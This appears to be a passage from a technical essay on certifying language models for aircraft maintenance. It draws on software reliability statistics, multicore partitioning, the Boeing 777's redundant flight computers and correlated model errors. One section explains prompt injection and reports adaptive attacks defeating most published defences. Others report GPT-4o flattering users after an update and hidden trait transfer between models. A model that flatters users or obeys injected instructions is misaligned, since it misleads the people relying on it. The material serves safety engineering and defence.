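The 3/n rule uses only the record of use, whereas Bayesian methods start with a prior belief about the failure rate and revise it as evidence arrives. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied these methods to an observer with no useful prior knowledge. After t₀ hours without failure, the observer's probability of a further t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the probability of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and a 95% probability extends to only about the next 53 hours.

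*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) gives a similar example for software that acts on demand. With a standard prior and 4,602 demands without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% in the next 46 demands and 18% in the next 1,000.

Stronger prior beliefs support stronger conclusions about reliability, but the assessor must be able to justify those beliefs. An assessor who tests a system for only a thousand hours, and wants to give it an even chance of running a million hours without failure, must already believe in that level of reliability before testing. The developer's past successes add little. If all n of its earlier projects met their reliability target, and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For ten projects, that is 11/12, or about 92%. Overconfidence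 is also common. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) starts from the observation that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong.

Later researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program has no faults, but has no opinion about how often it would fail if it does have them. After 10,000 uses without a failure, the chance that the next use will fail is about 4 in a million in the worst case. The simple rule for past successes, which leaves out the assessor's prior confidence, gives about 1 in 10,000.

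Littlewood and Strigini came to see this "probability of perfection" as the natural way to credit good development practice, which is evidence that faults are absent but weak evidence for any particular failure rate. The approach suits small programs with proofs of correctness. It is of little use for a language model that answers open questions, because nobody could defend any real confidence that such a model never makes a mistake. If that confidence is zero and the assessor has no other belief to replace it, the calculation supports no claim, however long the model has run without failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* defends worst-case results of zero on the ground that the method is only as conservative as the assessor's limited beliefs and observations allow.

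### How many of a billion chats count

A supplier might offer a record of a billion chats as evidence for using its model to read maintenance logs. If one chat in 100,000 resembles this use, only 10,000 chats count as relevant evidence. Even if none of them contained an error, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in 10,000. At one use per flight hour, that bound is low enough for a minor failure but 30 times too high for a major one.

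Chat records also miss errors. A wrong torque value in a fluent answer is easier to overlook than a crash, and few users who notice it will tell the supplier. If one error in ten is recorded, 10,000 chats without a reported error provide only about as much evidence as 1,000 chats that somebody checked and found correct. The records may also cover several versions of the model, so the table assumes, for illustration, that a tenth of the relevant chats used the current one.

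| Chats counted | Equivalent number of checked uses | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 billion | 3 in a billion |
| Those resembling the intended use | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Those that also used the current version | 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| The same, with one error in ten reported | 100 | 3 in 100 |

The result is still optimistic, because the formula assumes independent uses. A thousand people asking the same popular question provide little more evidence than one. We also have no sound way to adjust for the remaining differences between the old use and the new. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody knew how to measure the stress that an environment places on software, so results from one environment could not predict reliability in another. The problem is harder for a model that takes free text as input.

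An integrator can avoid most of these losses by collecting its own record. It could run the model alongside the mechanics for a trial period, hide the model's answers from them, and compare each answer with what they found. Every use would then be relevant, and the integrator would know about the errors.

### When the model changes

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later said that its tests before release had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company thought that its new use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training had contributed to the problem. Although the model was still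 called GPT-4o, a year of experience with earlier versions was weak evidence about this one. The episode is also a reason to distrust user ratings as an error log, since people may approve of a wrong answer that pleases them.

A model's behaviour can change even if the supplier doesn't change its weights. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some of their answers worse. In the worst hour, one of these faults sent 16% of the requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. A frozen version therefore has to include the serving software as well as the weights. An integrator can freeze both if it runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

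DO-178B does not settle whether a change resets service history to zero. Some reliability models reset the time after a major change, while others try to adjust for the change. Resetting discards the earlier successes, but it also discards the failure that prompted the change. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments* cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep both in the record and assume that the fix made no difference. Even this assumption may be too optimistic, because a fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to the harm a bad fix could do.

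More recent methods let an assessor give some credit for past use after a change, if there are grounds to believe that the software did not get worse. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes claims based on evidence that the risk of failure in a new situation is "no worse" than in the old one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews similar arguments for self-driving cars whose software changes. OpenAI's tests of its April update had seemed to provide that kind of evidence. An integrator would do better to keep a private set of questions from its own use and test each new version on them, much as medical regulators can require tests for updates that they approve in advance.

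The research on self-driving cars also covers staged deployment, in which an operator begins with limited exposure and expands it as the record of safe operation grows. For a language model, the supplier's release schedule may leave too little time for this. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year and querying the model once an hour, would collect 300,000 relevant uses in a year. That matches the figure for major failures, if the integrator checks every answer and finds no errors. If the supplier replaces the model after six months, the integrator has only half the record it needs, for a version no longer in use.

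## Commercial multicore processors: operating envelopes and partitioning

Chip makers also withdraw products on their own schedule. In March 2021 Transport Canada approved the PU-3000, an aircraft computer from the Montreal company CMC Electronics. Aviation Today (2021) reported that it was the first computer to reach level A with a multicore processor, a single chip with several processing units called cores. In the same month NXP, which makes the chip, issued a discontinuance notice covering the chip's family. Avionics companies can cope by stockpiling chips for years, and the design of a stored chip does not change.

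The chip is the four-core P3041, which NXP offers for network switches, routers and base stations as well as for aerospace and factory automation. CMC's first approved use was a flight director, which calculates the pitch and roll the pilot should follow.

Integrators usually cannot see the design of a commercial multicore processor, so they rely on an operating envelope, which is the set of inputs, settings and conditions for which they have evidence. They may not use the chip outside that envelope. If several functions share the chip, integrators also need partitioning, which stops a faulty function from taking memory or processing time from another.

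### Eight objectives for a commercial chip

The FAA sets out its expectations for commercial chips in section 6 of AC 20-152A, the hardware guidance that also limits credit for a design tool's history. The FAA published this guidance in 2022, after CMC's approval, so it describes what an integrator would do now. EASA's counterpart, which the two regulators developed together, is *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020).

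According to the FAA, chips have become harder to check because functions that used to sit in separate components, where an engineer could probe the connections between them, now share one package. The FAA's eight objectives cover functions at levels A to C, with fewer requirements at level C.

| Objective | What the integrator does |
|---|---|
| COTS-1: complexity | Classifies the chip as simple or complex and records why. The other objectives apply to complex chips. |
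| COTS-2: component management | Controls how chips are selected, qualified and tracked, and secures access to manuals, known errors and notices of changes. At levels A and B, also considers the chip's maturity. |
| COTS-3: use outside the specification | Shows that the chip is reliable and suitable wherever its use exceeds the maker's limits. |
| COTS-4: microcode | Justifies any low-level code inside the chip that the maker did not qualify or that the integrator changed. |
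| COTS-5: known errors | Assesses the errors that could affect the intended use and verifies a remedy for each. |
| COTS-6: failures | Identifies how the functions in use can fail, including failures with a common cause, and reports this to the system's safety assessors. |
| COTS-7: usage | Defines and verifies how the equipment uses the chip. At levels A and B, also shows that unused functions cannot disturb the others. |
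| COTS-8: critical settings | At levels A and B, provides and verifies protection against accidental changes to settings on which the function depends. |

A chip is complex if it has interacting parts, many modes and configurable data paths. A chip with multiple processing elements is also complex, so the P3041 qualifies. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* (2022) gives a digital temperature sensor as an example of a simple chip. Checking every configuration of a complex chip is impractical, and the remaining objectives are meant to compensate for that.

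The same guide lists signs of maturity: years in service, number of chips sold, relevant experience in other products, and a falling rate of newly discovered errors. It sets no numerical targets and leaves the decision to engineering judgement. The FAA's *Final Report for System-Level Assurance of Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2017), a draft research report that is not official policy, describes how companies plot new errors over time and adds that wide use does not guarantee that all errors have been found.

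Chip makers publish known errors in lists called errata. A useful entry describes the conditions that trigger the error, so the integrator can avoid them. New errors can appear after certification, so the integrator needs access to the list for as long as the equipment is in service.

Using a chip beyond its maker's limits requires a process called uprating. For example, an integrator installing a chip in a bay that gets colder than the data sheet allows would have to show that the chip performs in those conditions throughout the life of the equipment, and allow for differences between manufacturing batches.

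Under COTS-7, the integrator documents the operating envelope. The FAA defines a device's usage as an exhaustive list of conditions and constraints, including settings, timing, protocols and memory addressing. If the equipment stays within these limits, the chip should perform as expected. The integrator also records which functions are disabled and what keeps them disabled, much as the Windows NT supplier called only selected functions.

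### What replaces the design data

Integrators still lack the chip's design records, so they rely on the maker's documents, the record of errors, other customers' experience and their own tests of a narrow use. Protection elsewhere in the system covers some of what this evidence misses. But according to the 2017 research report, engineers can build only a coarse safety net around a chip because they don't know in detail what errors lie deep inside it.

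Suppliers sometimes provide more. Intel (2022) offers an airworthiness evidence package with reliability data, an interference analysis, and field failure reports with root causes. Some of this evidence came from Intel's earlier work to meet automotive and industrial safety standards. The vendors in Krodel's survey saw too little money in aviation to do this kind of work. An AI supplier might first produce such a package for hospitals or carmakers, and aircraft builders could then reuse it.

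The objectives are much harder to meet when the maker keeps its information secret. Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, had this problem with graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that usually runs language models. Its 2021 account is an appendix to EASA's *CoDANN II*. EASA at first kept the appendix confidential, then published it in January 2024.

Daedalean found that GPU makers replaced designs within a few years, often corrected errors in new drivers without announcing it, and treated the equivalent of a user manual as a trade secret. One AMD chip contained about 650 kilobytes of secret microcode that affected its power management and scheduling. Two GPUs sold as the same product could differ in timing, because the factory may have disabled different faulty regions in each. Daedalean signed the legal agreements the makers required but still could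 not get enough information to meet COTS-7. It preferred field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic the buyer configures. Makers may have become more open since 2021, but an integrator who wants to run a language model on board should check the hardware before spending money on the model.

### Partitioning on a single core

Aircraft builders once gave each function its own computer. The autopilot, the autothrottle and flight management ran on separate systems that exchanged little except sensor and control data, so a fault in one could not easily spread (Rushby 1999, *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*). In integrated modular avionics, several functions share a computer, and partitioning is meant to recreate the old barriers. In *Partitioning and Protection*, Rushby calls separate computers the mental "gold standard" for partitioning because they have no shared resources through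 which functions could interact.

DO-297 is RTCA's guidance on developing and approving shared systems of this kind. ARINC 653 is an industry standard for the interface between applications and a partitioned operating system. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), also known as AC 20-193, adapts a definition of robust resource partitioning from DO-297 and related guidance. It has three conditions:

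- No partition can contaminate the code, data or input and output areas of another.
- No partition can use more than its share of a common resource.
- A failure of hardware that serves only one partition cannot harm the others.

A hardware unit protects memory by comparing each access with a table of permitted addresses and blocking any outside it. Partitions exchange messages only through channels that the integrator set up in advance. In ARINC 653, these channels end in ports. A sampling port holds the latest message, which suits a value such as airspeed, and a queuing port keeps messages in order until the receiver reads them.

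To protect processing time, the operating system follows a fixed timetable, which repeats after a period called the major frame. Xen Project's *What is the ARINC653 Scheduler?* gives an example with three partitions. Call them A, B and C. A needs 1 millisecond (ms) in every 5, B needs 2 in every 6, and C needs 3 in every 10. The major frame is the least common multiple of the periods, 30 ms. One timetable that works is:

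| Partition | Time needed | Slots within the 30 ms frame |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 ms in every 5 | 0–1, 6–7, 10–11, 16–17, 20–21, 26–27 |
| B | 2 ms in every 6 | 1–3, 7–9, 14–16, 18–20, 24–26 |
| C | 3 ms in every 10 | 3–6, 11–14, 21–24 |

The slots add up to 25 ms, which leaves 5 ms idle. If C gets stuck in a loop at 4 ms, the operating system still stops it at 6 ms and starts A. C misses its own deadline, but A and B run as before.

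The operating system is now critical to every function on the computer. The FAA therefore expects the software that enforces partitioning to have at least the highest assurance level of anything it separates. Rapita Systems, which specialises in testing this kind of software, warns that compliance with ARINC 653 does not assure robust partitioning. *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS* (2023) points out that the requirements do not specify how to verify that partitions are isolated in memory.

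### How shared caches break the timetable

The timetable is designed for only one partition running at a time. On a multicore chip, partitions on different cores run simultaneously and compete for the same memory, the internal connections to it, and often a cache (a small, fast store of recently used data). One core can push another's data out of the cache, so the second core has to fetch it again from slower memory.

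Suppose that B takes 2 ms when the other cores are idle but 2.6 ms when a program on another core uses memory heavily. The operating system stops B at the end of its 2 ms slot, before it has finished. No other program has written to B's memory or run on its core during the slot, but the program on the other core has still slowed it down. The FAA calls a property of the platform that can cause such effects an interference channel. It considers time partitioning robust only if each partition stays within its allotted time whether the other cores are idle or all busy.

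CMC's approval relied on CAST-32A, a 2016 position paper that set out an earlier version of these ideas. CMC had to analyse every interference channel in the PU-3000. It told Aviation Today that it had decided early on to start by running only its own platform services across several cores, so that it controlled the interference patterns. The PU-3000's operating system, INTEGRITY-178 tuMP, also monitors and rations access to shared resources so that each application can meet its deadlines. Green Hills Software, which makes the operating system, says it invested 80 staff-years in multicore partitioning.

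### Finding, limiting and testing interference

AC 20-193 applies when at least two cores are active and something on the chip is at level A, B or C. The integrator first fixes the configuration: which cores are active, how fast they run, how they share memory, and whether energy-saving features may slow them down. The integrator then looks for interference channels. Rapita Systems divides these into obvious channels, obscure ones, and undocumented ones that engineers have to discover by experiment.

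Engineers can close some interference channels by switching off hardware or by giving each core its own section of the cache. They can manage others by limiting how much memory traffic a core generates. The integrator has to verify that these measures work and that total demand stays within the chip's capacity in the worst case.

The integrator must next show that each program has enough time to finish. On a platform with proven robust partitioning, it may test programs separately. Otherwise, it must test any program exposed to interference while all the other software is running. The FAA prefers tests on the real chip to simulations, because the maker keeps the relevant mechanisms secret and a simulation may therefore get them wrong. At levels A and B, the integrator must also design a way to detect failures in the chip and contain their effects, for example with a safety net independent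 of the chip.

If nothing on the chip is above level C and the safety analysis does not require robust partitioning, the integrator may skip the interference analysis but then has to test everything on the chip together. This could be worthwhile for a small system, although the integrator would have to repeat the tests for each new application.

The guidance does not cover software that moves between cores while running, or cores that each run several threads at once. The FAA says it left out the second case because industry and regulators do not yet know enough about it. Mercury, which makes computers for aerospace and defence, limited its choice of processor to four cores because the number of interference paths grows so quickly as cores and interfaces are added. A GPU can have thousands of processing units, though groups of them perform the same operations almost in step, which makes their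 timing easier to predict. Daedalean thought that meeting the European version of AC 20-193 with a GPU was possible but hard.

### An envelope for text

Part of the envelope carries over easily to a language model. An integrator can fix the model version, the standing instructions, the tools, the maximum length of input and output, and the settings that control randomness. Ordinary code can check all of these at start-up, including whether the weights file has changed. Fixing and checking them in this way is a fair equivalent of COTS-8.

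Input text is the hardest part of a model's operating envelope to define and check. A chip's data sheet gives its temperature limits in degrees, and a sensor can detect when the chip exceeds them. Engineers can also test the chip at the extremes of temperature and voltage and reasonably assume that conditions in between are usually no harsher. Text has no such scale, so engineers cannot treat an untested sentence as lying between two tested ones and infer the model's answer to it.

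Under EASA's planned guidance, developers of learned components would define an operating domain. An integrator could try to define one for text inputs by restricting their form. If mechanics chose from 200 components, 50 symptoms and 10 phases of flight, there would be 100,000 possible inputs, few enough to test them all. But a look-up table could then store the checked answers, and the aircraft would no longer need the model.

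A controlled language allows more freedom. The aerospace industry already writes manuals in Simplified Technical English, which has roughly 900 approved general words and limits sentences in instructions to 20 words. But 900 words can form about 10⁵⁹ strings of 20, and if only one in 10³⁰ made sense, that would leave 10²⁹ sentences. The restriction removes slang and some ambiguity, which probably helps the model, but there are still too many possible sentences to test them all.

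Another approach is to use a detector to flag unfamiliar text. It can turn each input into a list of numbers, measure how far this lies from the inputs used in testing, and reject anything too distant. Such a detector may catch a recipe sent to a maintenance system. It is much less reliable at distinguishing "the valve was not open" from "the valve was open", because the two sentences share a subject and nearly all their words. The model can also get a familiar-looking input wrong. An integrator therefore cannot rely on the detector as it would on a thermometer, and must test it for missed cases and false alarms, like the filters discussed earlier.

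### Rewording and repetition

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much a model's answers change when only the prompt's formatting changes in trivial ways, such as in spacing and separators (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*). The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points.

Later work suggests that part of this effect came from the way researchers scored the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that rigid scoring had exaggerated the differences. When another model judged whether an answer was correct, performance varied much less. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but even a rare change of answer matters for an aircraft function that is allowed to fail only once in 100,000 hours.

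The integrator can also test a model easily by rewording a question. If the model names different fault codes for two versions of the same question, at least one answer is wrong, and the integrator can tell this without knowing the right code. Matching answers are weaker evidence, because the model may make the same mistake each time.

Language models can also produce different outputs from identical inputs. The FAA's definition of determinism requires a predictable, repeatable outcome within a specific time. Language models normally choose at random among likely next words. Setting the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero makes the model choose the most likely word each time, but does not always make its output repeatable.

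Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

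The cause resembles interference between cores, in that other users' requests can affect the answer. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes which word is most likely. He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, their improved version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

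An integrator that runs its own copy of a model can accept this drawback, but one that rents access has to rely on the supplier to accept it. Repeatability lets engineers reproduce a failure and check whether a change has fixed it, though it does not make the answers more accurate.

### What a partition can do for a language model

Partitioning is well suited to protecting the rest of the system from a language model. The operating system can give the model a fixed area of memory and fixed time slots, and pause it when a slot ends. Limiting the model's output also bounds its total running time. If a model needs at most 2 seconds to read the longest permitted input and 50 ms for each token, a limit of 100 tokens keeps the total to 7 seconds of processing. The integrator would have to measure these times on the real hardware with the other software running, as AC 20-193 requires for ordinary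 programs. The integrator would also have to discard any answer that the limit cuts short.

A level D model could therefore share a chip with level A software if the computer has robust partitioning and nothing at level A depends on the model's output. Running the model on a separate computer is simpler and avoids most of the interference analysis.

Partitioning controls which messages may pass and how much memory and time each function uses, but it doesn't check whether a message is correct. If the model sends fault code 3 through an approved port when the right code is 4, the receiver gets the wrong code even though the partition worked correctly. Ariane 5's main computer had the same problem when it received a diagnostic pattern where it expected flight data. The model therefore needs the same assurance level as any function that relies on its output, unless there is a trusted check or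 an independent source between them.

### Instructions hidden in input data

Conventional computers can also keep data separate from instructions. The operating system can mark an area of memory as data only, and the processor will not run anything stored there. A language model has no equivalent barrier. It receives the integrator's instructions and the document it has to process as one sequence of tokens. If the document contains a sentence worded as a command, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Partitioning does not stop it, because the text arrives through an approved channel and breaks no memory or timing rule.

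Suppliers train models to ignore such commands and developers add filters, but these measures have had limited success against determined attackers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates close to zero. When the attackers adapted their methods to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

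A more promising approach is to rebuild the missing barrier outside the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system in which one model plans the task from the user's request alone. A second model extracts information from untrusted documents but cannot call any tools. Ordinary code carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses of it. In a standard test, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, while a system without the defence completed 84%.

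CaMeL protects actions and the flow of data but, like a partition, does not ensure that the data is correct. A hidden instruction can still make the second model summarise a document falsely, and the false summary can then travel along a permitted path. For an aircraft, the simplest precaution is to control who can write the input. An outsider has little opportunity to manipulate a model that reads only fault codes from the aircraft's own sensors. If the model also reads free text from contractors or passengers, the integrator should assume that any of them might be able to choose its answer, and should give that answer no more influence than the least trusted of them would have.

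## The Boeing 777 flight computers: using different processors to catch design faults

Partitioning cannot correct a function that sends wrong output through an approved port. Boeing faced this problem in the most critical function of the 777, flight control. The 777, which entered service in 1995, was Boeing's first airliner with fly-by-wire controls, in which computers turn the pilot's movements into electrical commands for the surfaces that steer the aircraft. The 777's flight computers used general-market processors: Intel's 80486, also used in office PCs; Motorola's 68040, also used in Apple Macintoshes; and AMD's 29050, from a family common in laser printers.

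A commercial processor can contain a design error that its maker's tests missed. In 1994, users learned that Intel's Pentium chip gave slightly wrong answers to certain rare divisions. Three computers with that chip would all have given the same wrong answer, so comparing their outputs would not have revealed the error. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail for the same reason, as Ariane 5's two identical units did. Boeing guarded against it with dissimilar redundancy, which means backing up a component with others that do the same job but have different designs.

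### Three computers with three lanes each

*Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy in computing, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication. The aircraft has three primary flight computers. Each is a box containing three separate computers, called "lanes", and every box uses the same three types of processor, one per lane. *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems* (Yeh, 2005), a patent application for a later design, explains that the lanes also use different compilers, which translate source code into a processor's instructions.

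Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, describes how the system compares outputs:

1. All three lanes in a computer calculate the same commands, but only one of them, the master, transmits.
2. The lanes compare their results. If one lane's output is wrong, the other two mark it as failed and the computer carries on without it.
3. The three computers exchange commands, and each selects the middle value. If the commands for a surface are 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 degrees, the computers send 2.1. An average would have been 4.4.
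4. Four separate units, mostly analogue, convert the selected command into a signal for the actuators.

The inputs are redundant too. For example, the computers use the middle reading of three radio altimeters. If one altimeter has failed and the other two disagree by more than a set amount, the computers use neither. The system has enough redundancy that an airline may fly for ten days with two of the nine lanes out of action, provided those two are in different computers.

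If one type of processor has a design fault, each computer loses one lane and the other two outvote it. The later design saves money by using only two lanes. A disagreement between them reveals a fault but not which lane has it, so the system has to shut out the whole computer. To avoid shutting it out over a brief mismatch, the system keeps a score that rises when the lanes disagree and falls when they agree, and acts only when the score passes a limit. This works for a controller that repeats its calculation many times a second, but a language model that answers one maintenance question gives the system only one comparison.

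### What Boeing kept the same

The original plan was to write the software in three languages, C, Ada and PL/M. Pilgrim, an engineer at BAE Systems, which supplied the computers, says the team ended up using a subset of Ada on three different processors. The lanes therefore share requirements and a source program, and a mistake in either would affect all nine. Bartley calls the lanes identical, presumably because they perform the same calculations.

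Schedule pressure may have contributed to the change. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reports that problems assembling and testing the controls forced Boeing to abandon a "conservative development strategy", which may have been the three-version plan, and that the final software arrived 11 months late. There is also a technical case for a single program, because engineers can concentrate all their level A verification on it, and three teams working from the same specification would all inherit its mistakes. If a fault disables all the flight computers, the 777 has a simpler mode in which the analogue units ignore them.

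### How a small shared cause dominates

Suppose each of two channels fails with probability p = 10⁻⁴. If they fail independently, both fail with probability p² = 10⁻⁸. If a fraction β of each channel's failures has a cause that also disables the other channel, the probability that both fail is about βp + ((1 − β)p)².

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Probability that both channels fail | Compared with independence |
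|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 times |
| 1% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 times |
| 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 times |

Even if only 1% of a channel's failures come from a common cause, that cause accounts for nearly all the remaining risk. A third channel would hardly help if the same cause disabled it too. The integrator therefore needs to know how often the channels fail together, which is much harder to measure than how often each one fails.

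### Knight and Leveson's experiment

N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

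The students had instructions not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran a million random tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

The programs were individually good. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of tests. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. The counts imply that when one program failed, another chosen at random had a 1.8% chance of failing on the same input, compared with about 0.05% if failures had been independent.

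About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared ones tended to be subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Programs from both universities shared faults, so training at the same university does not explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the mistakes that others made.

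Eckhardt and Lee had offered an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder than others, so programs tend to fail on the same ones even if their programmers never communicate. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, one program fails at the average rate E[θ], and two fail together at the rate E[θ²]. This equals E[θ]², the rate if failures were independent, plus the variance of θ, so it is higher whenever difficulty varies. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, each program fails on 10% of hard inputs, and no program fails on the rest. One program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs, but the actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 10,000.

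### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the student programmers had worked without a proper development method, that the program was too small to allow much diversity, and that the testing was inadequate. They believed a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

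In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that they could find no evidence that their critics' studies had tested for independence. The latest UCLA study had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, a point that *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) developed. The 64-page UCLA specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA team led by David Eckhardt, which included the UCLA critic John Kelly, then collected similar data for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* and also rejected the assumption of independence.

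| Experiment | Programs | Test inputs | Average failure rate of one program | Average failure rate of three with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |
| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| Kelly's earlier study at UCLA | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Kelly's inputs may have been deliberately difficult, so his rates are hard to compare with the others. Voting clearly helped in the two large experiments. It reduced failures nearly 20-fold for Knight and Leveson's programs, but the reduction would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson objected to calculating reliability as though failures were independent. They did not reject the technique itself, although they said it "would not be our first choice".

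The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic held that a system fails only if its versions agree on a wrong answer, whereas Knight and Leveson also counted the lack of a majority as a failure. The right definition depends on whether the system can safely stop when its versions disagree. On the Airbus A310, two different programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if they disagree for long enough, because the aircraft can land safely without it. A Swedish railway system responded to disagreement by turning its signals red. An aircraft's primary flight controls have to keep working, so for them the lack of a majority is a failure.

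Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at aviation's strictest reliability levels, experiments cannot justify the assumption that programs fail independently. To show that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to test the pair for as long as they would test a single program with the same target.

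### How often language models make the same mistake

Cost used to be the main practical objection to N-version programming. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have begun experimenting with many implementations of one specification. If the same model writes all of them, though, the result is closer to having one programmer write three programs than having three programmers write one each.

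An integrator could also use models from different suppliers as the lanes, asking each one which of five fault codes fits a maintenance log. This approach assumes that the models tend to make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examining more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match only 33% of the time.

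Models with the same supplier or architecture shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when both supplier and architecture differed. This is discouraging because those are the models an integrator would choose. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

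Errors in the tests probably account for some of the overlap. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, contain errors. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both know the right answer appear to share a mistake. This inflates the overlap most for the most accurate models, since they make few real errors. The strongest models of 2026 are much better than those in these studies, so the 60% figure is a reason to watch for shared errors, but it should not be used in a safety calculation for current models.

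Different models give similar answers even to questions with no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver.

### Why different models share mistakes

Suppliers train their models on much of the same public text, so a common misconception or a misprinted torque value can affect all the models. Most language models also use variants of one architecture, learn to predict the next word, and are then trained further on human or automated ratings. Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies too, because an ambiguous log entry is hard for any model to interpret.

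Some models also learn from other models' outputs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples produced with its own R1 model. An integrator who combined R1 with one of these Qwen models and one of these Llama models would have three model families, but two of the models would have been trained on examples produced with the third.

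Such training can transfer more than the visible content. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had no apparent connection to owls. The effect appeared when both models started from the same base model, but generally not when their bases differed. A shared base is therefore a possible common cause that nobody could find by reading the training data.

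Boeing knew that three companies had designed its three processors. Buyers of language models seldom know what data the models were trained on or which other models helped produce that data, so an integrator has little chance of showing the FAA that two closed models are independent.

### What agreement between models is worth

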